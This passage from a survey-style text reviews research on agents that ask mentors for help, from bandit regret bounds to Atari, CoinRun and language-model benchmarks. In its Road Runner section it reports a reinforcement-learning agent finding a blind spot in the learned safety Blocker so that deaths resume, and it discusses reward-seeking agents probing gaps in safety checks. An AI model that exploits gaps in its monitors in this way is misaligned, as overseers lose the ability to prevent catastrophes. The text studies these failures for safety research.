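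Suppose a delivery robot has learned to drive on dry, level floors. For each trip, it can either commit, driving as it has learned to, or abstain and stay parked. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the robot finds out the reward only if it commits. The conditions of each trip are represented by a point in space, with ordinary conditions at the origin, where committing is known to be worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The robot learns which conditions it can trust its driving in, but its driving doesn't improve.

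This is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and learns only about the one it chose. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can make the expected regret infinite. It happens when the agent commits on the first trip, the reward falls steadily with distance, and very distant conditions are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

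Caution can't always keep regret low. Suppose that L is 1 and the robot will make 1,000 trips, all at a distance of 1,000. In one world, committing there always earns 1, and in the other it loses 999. A robot that never commits gives up a total reward of 1,000 in the first world, and one that commits even once has a regret of at least 999 in the second. The robot has no evidence before its first attempt, so its expected regret is about 500 or more in at least one of the worlds. This is the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, except that the harm comes from a single trip instead of a locked door.

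The paper's algorithm explores only near the origin. It divides the space into small bins and draws a trusted region around the origin, with a radius that grows with the length of the run. Inside the region, the robot commits unless it already has enough evidence that committing in that bin does harm. Outside, it always abstains, even where driving would have been fine. This limits the loss from each experiment. The reward at the origin is positive, so with L at 1, a trip at a distance of 10 can't lose more than 10. Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is sublinear if the trips are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They measure regret against the best choice for each trip, since there is no mentor to compare with. The bound again depends exponentially on the number of features.

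This removes the mentor, but also much of the original difficulty. The robot's choices don't affect which trips come next, so it can't enter a trap. A catastrophe is just a very large loss, and sublinear regret permits large losses as long as they are small compared with the length of the run. The robot also needs an action that is always safe. Staying parked may be one, but a surgeon can't stop halfway through an operation, and a car can't always stop on a highway.

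Plaut suggests combining the two kinds of caution, which neither theorem covers. The agent would do nothing, or follow some fallback policy, until its mentor replies. This would help when the mentor is slow to answer, whereas the 2026 theorem assumes a reply within the same step.

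## Experiments with trained agents that ask for help, 2017 to 2026

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues assume that an agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, and the Bayesian theorems assume a suitable prior. Neural-network agents come with neither this ability nor such a prior. Since 2017, researchers have given these agents outside help and measured how many errors remain, how often the agents ask for help and whether they ask at the right moment. Unlike the small grid test of Mentee, these experiments do not run the theorems' algorithms, but they show how well some of the assumptions fit trained agents.

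### Four and a half hours of watching

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues supervised agents that were learning three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, which then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

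The experiments defined one catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, letting the agent's bird die on the first level. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, or one death every 10,000 frames.

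The rule for Pong is close to a threshold on the paddle's height, the simplest kind of policy in the theorems of Plaut and colleagues. The Blocker learned it from 120 examples of a catastrophe, and it stopped even an agent that had earlier learned to seek out the forbidden zone. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied, and some of them raise the agent's score. An agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned instead to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognize the danger. The death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained version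 reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Bengio and colleagues worry about the same failure in their guardrail. The agent of Plaut and colleagues never sees a reward, so it has no incentive to seek out gaps in its check for precedents. An agent that maximizes reward lacks this protection, even if designers add a similar check.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether an agent still needs the Blocker after it has learned to avoid catastrophes. They stopped blocking the agent and relied on a large penalty instead. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. The cause seems to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned about situations it no longer meets. A neural network that stops asking for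 help may therefore lose the knowledge that made it safe to stop. The agent of Plaut and colleagues avoids this problem by storing its precedents permanently.

### How long a person would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labor by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 is this low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, the number rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that competent from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many different rooms, they expect at least a year.

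A safer agent therefore takes more of a person's time to supervise in this way, because the person has to wait longer for each error. As one remedy, they suggest letting the person take a break and return when the agent approaches a part of the environment it has not visited before. They add that the system that calls the person back must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. This remedy is close to the rule that Plaut and colleagues later analyzed, and both depend on the ability to recognize unfamiliar states.

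According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that train robots with human help still generally rely on an operator to monitor the robot continuously, decide when to step in and choose the correction. The paper's own method gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup.

### An overseer that never errs

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) had already tested blocking in simpler settings, with a program in place of the person. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle exceeded a speed limit. Over 400,000 actions, an agent free to break the limit earned total rewards around five times worse than one that the program blocked from doing so. The program read the speed directly, so it could not make an error.

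Abel and colleagues also considered an overseer that estimates the long-term value of every action with an error of at most β, and blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This rule never blocks the best action, and every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. On the fragile lever machine, the green lever is worth ½ and the red one 0, so an overseer with errors below ⅛ would always block the red lever. Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's policy as a whole, but their proof covers only one action at a time, and small losses can add up over a run. The overseer must also know roughly where every action leads, which is a demanding assumption.

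### What a watcher has to foresee

Cohen and Hutter doubt that mentors have this kind of foresight, since a person may not see the danger in a sequence of actions they would never carry out themselves. For example, a chemist might never combine twelve particular substances in a certain order, because nobody has a reason to. The chemist could watch a machine complete the first eleven steps without seeing anything wrong.

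Cohen and Hutter mention *Trial without Error* as an example of supervision by a watching mentor, but its results cannot settle the objection. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, such as a paddle entering a zone it can turn back from. They left out errors like losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Abel and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, using the example of a fast car that a person has to stop well before it reaches an obstacle. The failure in Road Runner was also of a different kind, because the network that imitated the person missed a coyote that a person would have seen coming.

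A mentor who acts on request avoids this problem only if the agent asks early enough. If the machine performs eleven steps and asks about the twelfth, the chemist has to work out what is already in the flask. So an agent that asks rarely but too late could lose much of the benefit of asking.

### Asking after the fall

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie et al., 2022) describes an agent that asks for help only when it estimates that it is already stuck. Xie and colleagues call a state irreversible if the agent cannot get back from it without help. In one simulated task, for example, a robot arm inserting a peg may knock it off the table, and somebody then has to put it back. The agent learns to predict irreversible states from a person's labels and receives a very low reward for entering them. It requests a reset whenever it estimates that its current state is more likely irreversible than not.

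The person has to label only a few states in each record. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the label changes at most once. The person judges the state in the middle of the record, then the one in the middle of the half where any change must lie, and so on. For a record of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 labels.

In a maze with trenches, the agent needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. For a simulated running robot that can flip onto its back, it needed about 8,700, compared with 3 million for a method that requires a label at every step. In the peg task and another tabletop task, the agent asked for 124 and 80 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps, and it asked less often as training went on. It needed far fewer resets than an agent using the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues, which learns reversibility without labels.

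The declining requests resemble what the theorems guarantee, but the experiment assumes that someone can undo every error, which the theorems are meant to avoid assuming. The agent may even move at random after it detects that it is stuck, to collect more examples of irreversible states. Random movement is harmless when the worst outcome is a peg on the floor, but a surgical robot could not learn this way.

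Xie and colleagues also prove that the agent loses little reward if its estimates of reversibility are accurate everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of the maximum would require an error of at most about 0.005 percentage points in every state. The network in the maze was far less accurate, and marked almost everything off the path to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. The agent still did well because it didn't need to go to those places.

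### The coin in the middle

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent asks for help before it makes an error. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so the agent learns to run right. In the test levels, the coin may be anywhere, and the agent jumps over it and keeps running. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

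A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor. The first agent asked it for an action whenever some measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold. Five of the rules for asking used the agent's confidence in its action, such as the probability of the action it considered best. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely, and they performed about equally well. But in the individual runs that Trinh and colleagues examined, the agent seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin.

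They then tried Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unusual inputs. It trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags any input mapped too far from it. This worked better than the confidence rules, especially when the detector received the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. However, an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the confidence rules.

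Random asking probably did well because it brought in the mentor early in the level, and the mentor could then steer the character toward the coin over many steps. Random asking would do much worse in the room with two doors, where a single step decides the outcome. The result mainly shows that the detectors contributed little.

To find out how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. The first rule received the raw image and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the test levels often place the coin. Both rules far outperformed random asking. The second rule's behavior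 suggests that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin, presumably because an agent that only has to run right can ignore it.

This is a serious problem for any theorem that relies on distances between states. A detector that uses this representation may assign a distance of zero to two scenes that differ only in the coin, as with the two patients who differed only in an unrecorded allergy. Here, though, the image contained the information, and the network learned to discard it when trained for reward.

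### Nineteen environments and no best rule

Results from one video game give limited support for a general conclusion. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which Plaut also co-wrote, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. As in CoinRun, the agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones with a simulated expert available. Its score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for each step on which the expert took over, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

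The agent had no access to the expert during training, so the designer had to choose a threshold for asking for help without seeing the two work together. Danesh and colleagues simulated this situation on the training tasks, using the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent that needs help. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The simulation requires a rough estimate of how badly the agent will perform on the new tasks, and the comparison left out environments where no suitable undertrained copy was available.

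No single method was best in more than three environments, and random asking again beat more sophisticated rules in several. Confidence rules clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun. A designer therefore cannot assume that a rule will work in one environment because it worked in another. The best usable method also left a lot of room for improvement in 10 environments, where a rule that had trained with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better. Such rules usually worked best when they could see the raw observations, which fits the finding that an agent's internal state may leave out what matters.

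In these scores, a missed question counts as lost reward within one episode, after which the environment restarts. The scores don't measure how often an agent would fail to ask a question that could have prevented a permanent failure.

### What the detectors miss

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested the detection of "out of distribution" (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training, separately from asking for help. They recorded a trained agent landing a simulated spacecraft, introduced nine kinds of disturbance and measured how well eight detectors detected each. Several detectors were highly accurate at detecting distorted sensor readings and sudden switches in operating conditions. Delayed observations and changes in the effects of the agent's actions remained difficult to detect.

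Those two failures are worrying because every state can look normal. If an engine loses power, the spacecraft's position and speed may be familiar while the usual action no longer has its usual effect, so even an accurate measure of distance between observed states would not reveal the failure. The theorems for MDPs exclude this problem by assuming that the agent sees everything relevant and that the transition rule never changes. Mittag and colleagues used one environment and one trained agent, so their results show which disturbances can be hard to detect, but not how often a detector would fail in practice.

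The size of a change also affects whether it is detected. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar actions in reinforcement learning from existing records. It was nearly perfect on actions that differed greatly from those in the records, but caught only a moderate share of slightly altered ones. If local generalization holds, missing a small change does little harm. But a change's size on the screen may have little to do with its importance. The coin in CoinRun, for example, takes up only a few pixels.

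### When language models ask a person

Many current agents are language models that write software or search databases, and some have a built-in way to ask the user a question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents ask when they should. They removed or obscured three to five details in each of 300 tasks. For instance, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent could get each detail only by asking about it, and it normally needed all of them to succeed.

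The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of missing details that the agent's questions covered.

| Model | Type of task | Solved with all details given | Solved when the agent must ask | Missing details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
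| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Even in the best result, the agent didn't ask about nearly 40% of the gaps. Some agents recognized their uncertainty but went ahead without asking. Another language model played the human and returned a stored answer only if the question matched one of the missing details. A real colleague might give a useful answer to a vague question. The models tested date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

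Most of the missing details became apparent only once the agent started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it couldn't. An agent therefore can't ask everything at the start, and has to keep judging whether its next step depends on something it doesn't know. Training seems to improve this judgment. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing details, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of the type it had not trained on.

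*HiL-Bench* gives agents tasks that they can almost never solve without asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how often three models asked questions of their own accord in 100 sessions each of incompletely specified office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then, as in CoinRun, the agent may already have acted on a wrong assumption.

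Whether an agent should ask for help also depends on how bad an error would be. If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as taking up a person's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. To follow this rule, it needs an accurate estimate of that chance. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models on five kinds of decision, including loan approval and content moderation, and found that they misjudged their own accuracy. Some models also handed decisions to a person much more readily than others.

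*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) returns to Bayes' rule to decide when an agent should ask for help. A weaker language model keeps a posterior over its own chance of success, updates it from signs of uncertainty in its output, and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The method has a regret bound that depends on how well the model's estimates match its real success rate. In simulations, the method failed when the two did not match, and it is not yet known whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.
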